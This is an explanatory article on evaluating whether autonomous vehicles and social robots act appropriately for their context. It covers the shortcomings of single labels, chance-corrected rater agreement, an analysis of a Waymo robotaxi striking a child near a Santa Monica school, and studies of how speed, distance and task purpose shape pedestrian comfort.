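# Judging whether an autonomous or assistive system acted appropriately: why one label or score is not enough

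## What does it mean to judge whether an action suits its situation?

Autonomous and assistive systems act among people. A driverless car drives down a street at some speed, a delivery robot moves along a pavement, a driver-assistance system sounds a warning early or late, and a phone app tells a blind pedestrian when to cross. Engineers, regulators and researchers have to judge whether such actions were good. They commonly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a fixed way of scoring, and usually record one category or number per case. People who watch the same car or robot tend to ask whether the action suited the circumstances, which is hard to capture in a single entry. Situational appropriateness is this fit between an action and its circumstances. The context is the set of facts that bear on it, such as speed, crowding, visibility, road surface, purpose and the people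 present.

Suppose a delivery robot passes a pedestrian at 1.5 metres per second, about the pace of a brisk walk, with half a metre to spare. If the corridor is otherwise empty and the pedestrian is an adult who has seen the robot coming, most people would probably accept this, but only just. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) drove a robot towards volunteers in a hallway. Those who met it at 1.4 metres per second rated their comfort 4.04 out of 5 on average, but comfort fell sharply when the gap shrank to around half a metre.

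Changing a single fact can change whether the pass is appropriate. In a crowded corridor, the pedestrian has nowhere to step if the robot misjudges the gap. On a dry floor, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops from this speed in about 0.56 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). On a wet floor with half the grip, it needs 1.1 metres, and the same pass becomes careless. If the pedestrian is a four-year-old, who may dart sideways without looking, half a metre is too little on any floor. With an adult and a dry floor again, slowing to a crawl would be courteous, but if the robot is carrying a defibrillator to someone who has collapsed, it delays the patient's treatment. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, note that high speed past bystanders suits a robot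 with urgent medical equipment better than one returning to its charger, although the two tasks may be geometrically identical.

The robot's trajectory (its path and timing) is the same in all five cases, so any score computed from the trajectory alone must also be the same. Yet a sensible observer would judge the action tolerable, careless or necessary depending on the case.

### Four questions inside "safe"

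Asking an observer whether any of these passes was safe combines four questions: whether harm occurred, how likely harm was, whether the system broke a rule, and whether a competent person would have acted the same way. The answers can support different judgments. On the wet floor, nobody was harmed and no rule covered the case, but the risk was high and a competent hospital porter would have slowed down.

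Harm is the easiest of these to check, but it is a poor guide to whether a single action was appropriate because it depends partly on luck. Most reckless passes end without contact, and a careful driver can still crash. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) collects cases from San Francisco, where emergency responders reported first 55 and later 74 incidents of robotaxis obstructing them. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had injured a person. The responders still treated them as safety problems, which was reasonable because people can die when a fire engine arrives late.

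Engineers who say "safe" are mostly thinking about the likelihood of harm. ISO 26262, an international safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Risk is unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable "in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition therefore depends on context, which a label of "safe" leaves out. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that in ordinary speech, not being at risk suggests no chance of harm at all. An engineer and a passer-by could therefore agree on every fact in a clip and still give it opposite labels.

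Whether an action breaks a rule also affects whether people judge it appropriate. One American recall concerned a driving automation system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen expect that people would find this behaviour unreasonable, because it automates a violation of traffic law, even if rolling through clear junctions made the roads safer on balance by reducing rear-end collisions. But a driver may have to depart from normal road practice to make room for an ambulance, and it would be wrong for a car not to do so.

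Comparing a system with a competent person comes closest to judging whether its action suits the situation, because much of competence is adjusting to circumstances. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act uses this comparison. Under the heading *Statement of safety principles* (2024), it requires the government to write principles that aim to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published its draft in June 2026, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), and conceded that its evidence had produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. In six workshops, members of the public tended to describe this kind of driving by behaviour, like anticipating hazards or choosing a speed for the conditions, rather than by statistics or outcomes. The draft also focuses on behaviour, with separate principles for traffic law, hazards,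 road and weather conditions, and the road users most at risk. It sets no numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to yield meaningful collision figures, and partly because those figures only become available after the decision to allow a vehicle on the road.

Under rules that a UN forum adopted in June 2026, driverless vehicles must pose no unreasonable risk, drive at least as well as a competent human, and obey traffic rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A vehicle can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so its manufacturer can't tell from the label "unsafe" alone what to fix.

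### What one value can drop

Researchers ask people, called raters, to judge a system's behaviour, and can record their answers in several forms. A single label gives the whole answer for a case as one category, such as safe or unsafe. A scalar score is one number for the quality of a whole action or episode. For example, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues gave their raters a slider from 0 ("extremely bad") to 1 ("extremely good").

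Two other forms keep more information. A rating distribution preserves the full spread of answers instead of reducing it to an average or a majority vote. An acceptable set lists all the actions that would suit the situation. With a child ahead, for example, the robot could stop, wait at a distance, or creep past along the far wall. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) comes close to this form by having labellers mark each of ten possible driving actions in a scene as safe, unsafe or reasonable. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) uses acceptable sets.

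Single labels and scalar scores are easy to collect and make it easy to rank systems, which largely explains their popularity. But they leave out information, most easily the circumstances of the action. Suppose a rater who knew about the defibrillator gave the robot's pass a score of 0.8. If a dataset records that score without mentioning the defibrillator, a developer who trains a robot on it rewards the robot for hurrying past everyone.

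A low score also doesn't show which dimension of quality was lacking. A score of 0.4 could mean that the system moved too fast, came too close, was hard to predict or delivered the parcel late, and each problem needs a different fix. A total can even conceal a growing harm. Koopman and Widen imagine automation that halves total road deaths while pedestrian deaths double. Someone who looked only at the total would miss that increase.

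Whether an action suits its situation also depends on how events unfold over time. Suppose one robot starts to slow four metres from a pedestrian and passes gently, while another drives fast towards the pedestrian and swerves at the last moment. Both may come no nearer than half a metre, so one label for the whole encounter can easily treat them alike. The driving assessment in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) starts with a pass or fail, where a pass means no collision in any sampled test case, and then examines the safety margins in each phase of a conflict. A larger margin is not always better, because a car that brakes harder or earlier than the drivers around it expect may cause a rear-end crash.

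Averaging also removes the differences between raters. On a five-point scale, ten people who all answer 3 produce a mean of 3, and so do five who answer 1 and five who answer 5. In the second group, half the observers were alarmed. The mean doesn't show whether that split came from error or from a real difference between people.

The richer forms solve only part of the problem. A distribution of ratings doesn't show the circumstances being judged unless the context is recorded with it, and a set of acceptable actions that lists only "stop" doesn't specify when braking should begin.

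### Agreement beyond chance

Before relying on labels, researchers usually check whether the raters agree. The natural measure is raw agreement, the percentage of cases given the same label. This is misleading for safety data because most of the cases are safe. The dashcam collection behind *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026) has about 53,000 short clips, of which 43,000 show normal driving, 9,000 a near-collision and 1,000 a collision. Two people who labeled the clips at random in those proportions, without watching any, would agree on about 69% of them.

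Chance-corrected agreement measures how far raters agree beyond what their label frequencies alone would produce. The best-known version, for two raters, is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

Observed agreement is the share of cases with matching labels. Expected agreement is the share that would match if each rater used labels at their usual frequencies but ignored the clips. Kappa is the agreement the raters achieved above the expected level, divided by the most they could have achieved above it. It is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when observed agreement equals expected agreement, and negative when it is lower.

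Suppose two raters each mark 90% of clips safe, and their labels match on 90% of clips. If they paid no attention, both would say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of clips and both would say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so expected agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.08 / 0.18, which is only about 0.44. For 100 clips, the counts have to be these:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
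|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Of the 15 clips that at least one rater called unsafe, the two agreed on only 5. If they had never agreed on an unsafe clip, raw agreement would still have been 80%. If each had marked half the clips safe, expected agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

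The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), and both said yes for 52 of those, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers artificially balanced the yes and no answers and left the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77.

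Safety labels from language models are a starker example. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had models judge whether a chatbot's answers were safe, then checked whether each model gave the same label when the answer was translated into other languages. On advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, one model's labels matched 98.67% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two sets of labels, was 0.09. Another model's labels on violent and criminal topics matched slightly less often, 97.39% of the time, but were more reliable, with an alpha of 0.79.

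A low kappa doesn't prove that the raters were careless, because a rare category can lower it on its own. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) stresses that expected agreement comes from a model of how raters would assign labels, not from observation, and a different model gives a different coefficient. Some statisticians recommend an alternative called AC1 when one category dominates and the sample is small. Others object that AC1 measures something else and so cannot simply replace kappa. Verbal scales for interpreting kappa are of little help, since a value of 0.18 counts as "slight" agreement on one and "poor" on another. Kowalska and colleagues call such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary.

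Reporting agreement separately for each category is more informative. Agreement on a label is twice the number of cases to which both raters gave it, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. The two examiners reached 94% agreement on dogs fit to breed and 22% on dogs unfit to breed. The two clip raters above reached 94% on safe clips and 50% on unsafe ones, where correct labels matter most for a safety benchmark.

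## Was 17 miles per hour too fast outside a school?

On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi operated by Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and left her with minor injuries. The car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25, and Waymo says it braked sooner than an attentive person would have. An observer could call this "safe" because of the braking or "unsafe" because of the injury. Neither label covers whether the car's speed was appropriate before the girl came into view, which is the point most in doubt.

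### The street at drop-off time

The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation five days later. Its opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), places the collision within two blocks of the school during drop-off hours. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV.

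The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, had video from a school camera and from the Waymo. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo was empty, having just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left and drove north past five vehicles queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the side away from the Waymo, went round the front of it and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo braked, hit her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

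The two accounts differ on whether the SUV was double-parked or waiting in the queue. The NTSB's version came later and draws on video, so it is probably more accurate. It also makes it less surprising that the girl appeared, since parents often let children out of cars queuing outside a school.

The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was therefore likely speeding moments before the crash. This is possible, but it doesn't follow from the published figures. If the car braked at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needed about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, so it would have started braking roughly 8.5 metres after leaving the school zone. A car leaving the zone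 at 15 mph could reach 17 mph in that distance by accelerating gently, at about 0.75 metres per second squared. The NTSB has not said how fast the car was going inside the zone.

Neither federal investigation has publicly reached a conclusion. NHTSA's is a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a process that can end in a recall, and it covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported no outcome when it mentioned the evaluation on 9 November. The NTSB has released only preliminary information and has not yet determined the probable cause. NHTSA also asked Waymo how it maps school zones and sets the speed limit in them, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders can't tell whether the software treated the children,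 the guard and the queue as reasons to slow down.

### What Waymo's comparison tests

Waymo defended the car in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), writing that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

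If the figures are right, this is a real benefit. An impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, because energy rises with the square of speed. Many human drivers would also have been going faster to begin with. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who directs a programme on autonomous vehicles, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones.

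The model behind the 14 mph figure is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), the post the company linked to when it made its claim, describes it as a model of a human driver's response time and evasive action. Waymo's engineers fitted it to data on real drivers and use it to test new software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains the method. The engineers run the software through scenarios, mostly in simulation, in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. They then compare the outcome with what the modelled driver would have achieved.

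This test is demanding in some ways. The modelled driver watches the road all the time, which no real driver does. The engineers also simulate it braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keep the best result, while a real driver has to pick one in the moment. When Waymo's researchers placed the modelled driver in reconstructions of real fatal crashes, where it had to respond to someone else's mistake, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk.

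Waymo's model can't show whether the car approached too fast, because it covers only a driver's response time and evasive action. Waymo's post doesn't give the modelled human's starting speed, though "in this same situation" most naturally means that the human was also doing 17 mph when the girl appeared. A driver who approached at 12 mph could not have hit her at 14 without speeding up. So Waymo did not compare its car with a driver who had already slowed to 10 or 12 mph because children were about.

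If both started at 17 mph and braked equally hard, a difference of about 0.3 seconds in reaction time accounts for the whole difference in impact speed. With braking at 7 metres per second squared, a driver who hits the girl at 14 mph has braked for only 1.3 metres, compared with 3.6 metres for the Waymo. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. A computer could plausibly react that much faster than an attentive person, so the published numbers are at least consistent with a shared starting speed.

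Waymo's researchers distinguish avoiding a conflict from avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun, and they built NIEON to measure only the second. *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022), a blog post from the time of NIEON's release, called Waymo's good results against the model "only half the story". A safe driver also doesn't make avoidable mistakes, and driving too fast past a school could be one.

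The method also assumes part of what is in dispute, because it treats the car as responding to another party's surprising action. A critic of the car's speed would deny that a child running out between cars should surprise anyone outside a school at 8:30 in the morning. Kusano and colleagues justify the benchmark by defining reasonable human driving as attentive and unimpaired. That definition is too narrow, because a sober driver who never looks away from the road can still go too fast for the conditions.

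A smaller reason for caution about the 14 mph figure is that Kusano and colleagues designed the test to compare performance across groups of scenarios, whereas Waymo published one number for one collision, with no range. The researchers also concede that the software can't beat the model in every variation, and that applying the model sometimes takes expert judgement.

### How much a lower speed would have helped

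A short calculation shows how sensitive the outcome was to approach speed. It is an illustration and not a reconstruction of the crash. The stopping-distance formula used earlier for the delivery robot extends to a car that is still moving at impact:

$$v_{\text{start}}^2 - v_{\text{impact}}^2 = 2 \times \text{deceleration} \times \text{distance}$$

The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, which reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. A car with the same brakes and braking distance could achieve the same reduction from any starting speed. The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so a car that started below 15.9 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. At 15 mph, the limit that applied 40 feet earlier, it would have stopped about 0.4 metres short of her.

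For the modelled human, again assuming a 17 mph start, the same calculation gives √(17² − 14²), or about 9.6 mph. So although fast reactions helped the Waymo a lot at 17 mph, a person with ordinary reactions who passed the queue at 9 mph would have done better, because they would not have hit her at all.

The calculation treats Waymo's approximate speeds as exact, but "under 6" could mean 5, which would raise the threshold to about 16.2 mph. It also ignores the time brakes take to reach full force. A slower car covers less ground before its brakes come on, so it has more room to stop than the calculation assumes.

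The biggest omission is timing, because a slower car would have reached the spot later, when the girl was somewhere else. She was crossing from the car's left to its right and was near its right headlight at impact, so she had almost cleared it. A car arriving slightly later might have missed her even without stopping. A car that had driven faster from the junction might also have missed her, by passing before she stepped out. Replaying that one second can make either a lower or a higher speed look better, so it's a poor way to decide which speed was appropriate.

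The car's speed is better judged by considering all the moments when a child might have run out. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 11.7 metres to stop from 17 mph, but only 5.9 metres from 10 mph. Slowing to 10 mph roughly halves the stretch of road in which the driver can't stop for a child, and adds about nine seconds to the journey over 100 metres. This car was empty and had just finished a trip, so it had less reason to save those nine seconds than an ambulance might have had.

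### Laws that tie speed to conditions

Traffic law has long judged speed by more than the posted limit. California's basic speed law forbids anyone to drive faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, the visibility, the traffic and the surface and width of the road, or at any speed that endangers people or property. A speed below the posted limit, such as Waymo's 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, is lawful unless someone clearly proves that it broke the basic law.

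NHTSA is similarly investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school at drop-off time and the presence of young pedestrians. Compliance with posted speed limits is one of the things the agency expects to examine.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes its "careful and competent" driver from older criminal law. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver. A court applies that test to a particular person on a particular road. The 2024 Act applies the phrase to the design of a driverless vehicle, where there may be nobody at the wheel to prosecute, so the vehicle's makers have to work out in advance how a careful and competent driver would approach a school. "Careful" covers what a driver does before any hazard appears, which NIEON's "non-impaired" and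 "eyes on the conflict" do not.

International rules contain the same idea. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which the United States has not joined, requires drivers to choose a speed that lets them stop within their range of vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires the system to adapt its speed to the road and the weather and not to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Like the UN rules of June 2026, the engineering standard ISO 34502 offers a competent human driver as a benchmark. As quoted by Kusano and colleagues, its criterion is that an automated system should prevent any accident that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented. More accidents count as preventable if the benchmark driver is allowed to slow down before the child appears.

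Some conduct near children needs much less judgement because a fixed rule covers it. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a separate query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because they had kept passing school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, mostly after a software fix that should have prevented it. Claims Journal reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Even so, Riggs told KQED that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all the Austin incidents, and that people were reporting different situations as if they were the same. No such rule settles the Santa Monica case, and the car would have passed an automatic check against the posted limit, which many rule-based scores use.

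### The objection from hindsight

A defender of Waymo could reply that people apply standards like "reasonable" and "careful" with hindsight. Once a car has hit a child, almost any speed looks too high. People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The objection has some merit here, because NHTSA opened its investigation in response to a crash report. Nobody investigated the other cars that passed the same queue that morning, and some of them may have been going faster.

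A properly applied standard uses only what the driver could have known beforehand. British law explicitly requires a court deciding what a careful driver would have done to consider the circumstances the driver could be expected to be aware of, along with any that he or she actually knew about. NHTSA's question also depends on what could be known beforehand. The school, the time of day and the young pedestrians were all there before the girl stepped out, and the car had just let a passenger out at the school. Whether 17 mph was too fast therefore doesn't depend on the girl's injury, and the answer is the same for every car that drove past at that speed in the same conditions and hit nobody.

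This reply answers the hindsight objection, but it doesn't establish what speed would have been right. To stop for a child emerging three metres ahead, a driver with a one-second reaction time would have to be going less than 6 mph. Nobody expects that on every street with parked cars, so a careful driver has to weigh how likely a child is to appear. A child is much more likely to appear outside a school at drop-off time than on the same street at midnight. That makes a good case that the car should have been going slower than 17 mph, especially as slowing down would have caused so little delay. The strength of that case depends on what the car's cameras could see: how many children were on the pavement, how close they were to the road, and whether others had already climbed out of cars in the queue. NHTSA has asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before contact, and most of the evidence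 about whether the car was going too fast should be in the part before the girl appears.

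## How do speed, crowding and purpose change what people accept from a robot?

Researchers can send a small robot past people many times, change its speed, its task or the number of people nearby, and ask for a rating each time. Nobody can rerun the Santa Monica collision with a slower car or an emptier street, but these trials allow a similar comparison.

In one of the broadest of these studies, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues built SocNavData2026, a dataset of 4,427 trajectories of robots moving through rooms 6 to 10 metres across. Only 182 came from real robots. The rest came from simulators, partly because it would be unethical to drive a real robot dangerously among people just to collect low ratings. Raters watched each trajectory as a top-down video with a written description of the robot's task, then scored it on a slider from 0 to 1. The survey tool picked the task at random, so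 the same fast pass could be presented as an emergency or as a routine errand.

The researchers kept the ratings of only 22 of their 49 participants, which left 4,402 rated trajectories. Everyone had to rate the same 15 control trajectories, five of them twice. The researchers discarded the ratings of 15 people who didn't finish these, then dropped eight who contradicted themselves on the repeats and six whose ratings were too far from the group's average. Two people presumably failed both of the last two tests, since only 27 were excluded in total.

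It is sensible to drop raters who contradict themselves, but riskier to drop those who disagree with the group, because someone who thinks no errand justifies hurrying past a pedestrian can look the same in the data as someone who wasn't paying attention. However, the threshold for keeping a rater was low, at 0.2 agreement with the group average on a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements.

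The researchers compared the human scores with measures that engineers commonly compute from a trajectory, such as time to collision, which is the time left before the robot and person would meet if neither changed course. They also trained a neural network, SN26, to predict the human scores from many such measures together with the task. The table gives correlations on 211 trajectories held back from training. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship of the kind it measures. Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, and Spearman's uses only the rank order.

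| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance to people | 0.009 | 0.397 |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.121 | 0.313 |
| Robot reached its goal | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| Collisions with people | −0.385 | −0.374 |
| Collisions with objects | −0.387 | −0.365 |
| Most people within 0.4 m of the robot | −0.415 | −0.420 |
| SN26 (learned from ratings) | 0.797 | 0.684 |

SN26 did much better than any single measure, but the comparison was tilted in its favor because it combines most of the other measures and was trained on ratings from the same group of raters. A fairer comparison would have been with a simple formula that combined the hand-made measures. Still, the result shows that the ratings contain a pattern a model can learn. SN26's predictions differed from individual ratings by an average of 0.16 on the slider. On the control trajectories, where its predictions could be compared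 with the average of many raters, the difference was only 0.053.

### Why closeness alone predicts so little

The most surprising number in the table is the 0.009 for minimum distance, because robotics researchers have used distance more than any other measure to estimate comfort. Distance still seems to matter, given its Spearman correlation of 0.397, but not linearly.

Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, measured the shape of the relationship. They had 32 people walk down a corridor while a humanoid robot drove past at 0.35 metres per second, at distances from 50 to 130 cm. Average comfort rose from 4.12 out of 7 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm. Beyond 90 cm, each further step of 10 cm made no significant difference. This curve fitted the ratings well:

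$$\text{comfort} = 1 + a\left(1 - e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *d* is the distance between the centres of the robot and the person, *a* sets how high comfort can go, and *σ* sets how quickly it levels off. In the trials where the robot came closer each time, *a* was 5.71 and *σ* about 44 cm. At those values, moving the robot from 50 to 80 cm away adds 1.9 points of comfort, but moving it from 80 to 110 cm adds only 0.8. In a room 10 metres across, the closest approach could be several metres, and comfort barely changes over most of that range. A straight line fitted across the whole range would miss the steep part near the person.

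Distance from people is also not enough to judge a robot by, because a robot can do badly without going near anybody. One that hits a shelf, or stays parked in a corner and never reaches its goal, deserves a low score however far it keeps from people. How close a robot should come also depends on what it is doing. A robot that hands somebody a parcel has to enter that person's space, while a robot on its way to a charger usually doesn't.

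This last point may explain why another study found distance much more useful. Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, recorded a real robot in eight scenarios, such as passing someone in a corridor or taking a blind turn, with three runs of each. They showed top-down animations of the 24 runs to 70 people, who gave separate scores for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding others. The average distance to the nearest person was among the computed measures that best matched these scores, except those for smoothness. But the researchers had rescaled each measure within its scenario, so they were effectively comparing each run only with the other two in that scenario. Distance was a large part of what was left to judge, because the situation was fixed and the robot never exceeded 0.6 metres per second.

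No single measure covered everything the raters noticed. Average speed was related to foresight but not to friendliness. The total amount of turning didn't reflect smoothness, although Trepella and colleagues had expected it to. When they sorted the runs into two groups using all eleven measures, the result matched the human grouping no better than chance (−0.04 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). The best subset of measures reached 0.54, but they had tried 2,047 combinations on 24 runs, so some of that is probably luck. They still regard human surveys as the standard for final validation. *RESONATE* (2026), a newer testbed for service robots, also keeps human ratings of safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight separate.

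### Faster is usually worse, but slow can be odd

In the hallway trials by Jafari and colleagues, volunteers rated their comfort at an average of 4.04 out of 5 when the robot moved at 1.4 metres per second. A second group, who met it at 2.8 metres per second, gave an average of 3.56. Doubling the speed therefore lowered comfort by about half a point, which is less than one might expect for a machine moving at a runner's pace. The volunteers were mostly in their twenties and already inclined to trust robots, so other people might mind more.

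Speed and minimum distance were about equally related to comfort in these trials. Projected time to collision had the strongest relationship. It is the distance between robot and person divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. Suppose a person walks at 1.4 metres per second towards a robot 4.2 metres away. If the robot approaches at the same speed, the gap closes in 1.5 seconds, but if it approaches at 2.8 metres per second, the gap closes in one second. Neither speed nor distance alone gives this time. The measure's relative success here fits the pattern in the Italian and Spanish study, because every trial was the same kind of encounter, with one robot and one person meeting head-on. Minimum time to collision did poorly in SocNavData2026, which mixes many kinds of encounter.

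In a second experiment, Neggers and colleagues sent an industrial robot past 21 walkers at four speeds from 0.35 to 1.7 metres per second. Comfort generally fell as speed rose. Walkers rated their comfort at 4.55 out of 7 on average when the robot overtook them and 5.51 when it passed them head-on. The researchers tested overtaking only at the two higher speeds, which exaggerates the gap, but overtaking also scored lower when speed and distance were the same. The researchers suggest that people mind being overtaken because they can't see where a robot behind them is going.

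The slowest speed was an exception to the pattern. At distances above 80 cm, people were less comfortable with the robot at 0.35 metres per second than at 0.8. Neggers and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt awkward because they often had to wait for the slow robot to finish before the next trial, or may have wondered why a robot that could go much faster was moving so slowly. The second explanation is plausible because people in the first experiment also seemed to compare each pass with the one before. Their average rating was 5.64 when the robot came closer from trial to trial and 6.19 when it moved further away, although the distances were the same. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of social robot navigation, also lists both passing too fast and passing too slowly as causes of discomfort. Slower is therefore not always better, even without considering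 the robot's purpose.

People can care about how smoothly a robot moves as well as how fast. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, asked pedestrians to rate comfort, smoothness, distance and speed separately. They compared two navigation algorithms with human remote control. The algorithm that used time to collision made people more comfortable than the one that didn't, but the robot moved more slowly. People still preferred the human operator to both algorithms. Based on the separate ratings, this may be because the robot moved more smoothly under human control.

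### The same path on four errands

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues used SN26 to explore how a robot's purpose changes the score. Because the network needs numerical input, they had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rate each task description from 0 to 100 on ten properties, including urgency, risk, how fast the robot should move and how far bumping into a person would be justified. They then ran SN26 on 101 simulated paths past one or three people, at speeds from 0.2 to 1.6 metres per second, under four tasks.

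One robot carries laboratory samples that contain a deadly virus, and another delivers fragile objects in a hospital. In SN26, the highest speed was penalised more in these two tasks than in the others, and paths that ran close to a person scored lower. A third robot has just detected a fire in a restaurant and is looking for an extinguisher. Here passing close to people was more acceptable, and the slowest speed scored almost zero on every path, which makes sense because a robot moving at 0.2 metres per second takes 40 seconds to cross an 8-metre room. The fourth robot keeps track of who is in the office today, so its arrival time matters little. Slow speeds and long detours were penalised less in this task, although this was less clear when three people stood in the way.

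When the person was walking towards the robot instead of standing still, SN26 favoured a faster robot and penalised wide detours more. The researchers' explanation is that a walking person soon leaves the robot's path, so the robot gains nothing by taking a wide detour.

These contrasts fit common sense, but a model predicted them, and people did not rate those 101 paths. The fit may come partly from Claude, which had already estimated how fast a robot should move and how much room it should leave. But SN26 had to learn from human ratings how much weight to give those estimates, so the ratings probably contain at least some effect of purpose.

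The researchers' test suggests that each set of task features had only a small effect on overall accuracy. Removing the urgency features (task urgency and preferred speed) raised the average error from 0.160 to 0.162. Removing the features for risk raised it to 0.161, and removing those for importance raised it to 0.165. Removing the features for collisions raised it to 0.190. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues attribute the small effect of the task features to inconsistencies in the language model's estimates. The features may also overlap, because an urgent task is usually also important, so the network can lose one set and rely on another. Removing all the task features at once would show how much they matter together. A direct comparison of human scores for one trajectory under two tasks would be better still, and the dataset's format allows it.

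### Vacuuming, serving drinks and starting a conversation

Human ratings of household robots give more direct evidence that purpose matters. In *Mind Your Manners!*, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022) created the MANNERS-DB dataset from still images of a simulated living room. They varied the number and position of adults, children and pets, and whether music was playing. About 15 people per scene rated how appropriate various robot actions would be in it, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), and explained their answers.

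Whether a robot's position is appropriate depends on what it is doing. Raters found most chores more appropriate further from people, especially vacuuming, mopping and carrying large objects. The exception was starting a conversation, which they found more appropriate close to a person or group, and most appropriate when the robot and the nearest person faced each other. They rated the other actions most appropriate when neither faced the other.

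Some of these judgements reversed when the room was empty. Raters thought it was a good time to clean, since the noise would bother nobody, but a slightly worse time to serve food, because there was nobody to serve. Raters also found starting a conversation most appropriate when the robot was within touching distance. That result looks doubtful, because earlier research on human–robot distances led Tjomsland and colleagues to expect a peak further away. Raters may have felt less crowded looking at a picture of a robot than they would have in the room with it.

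The raters agreed much more about some actions than others. Tjomsland and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between scenes rather than between raters. For chores within a circle around the robot, it was 0.32 for vacuuming but only 0.05 for carrying drinks. They suggest that carrying drinks is less intrusive and that its appropriateness is more ambiguous. Knowing the scene therefore helps quite a lot in predicting how a person will rate vacuuming, but very little for carrying drinks.

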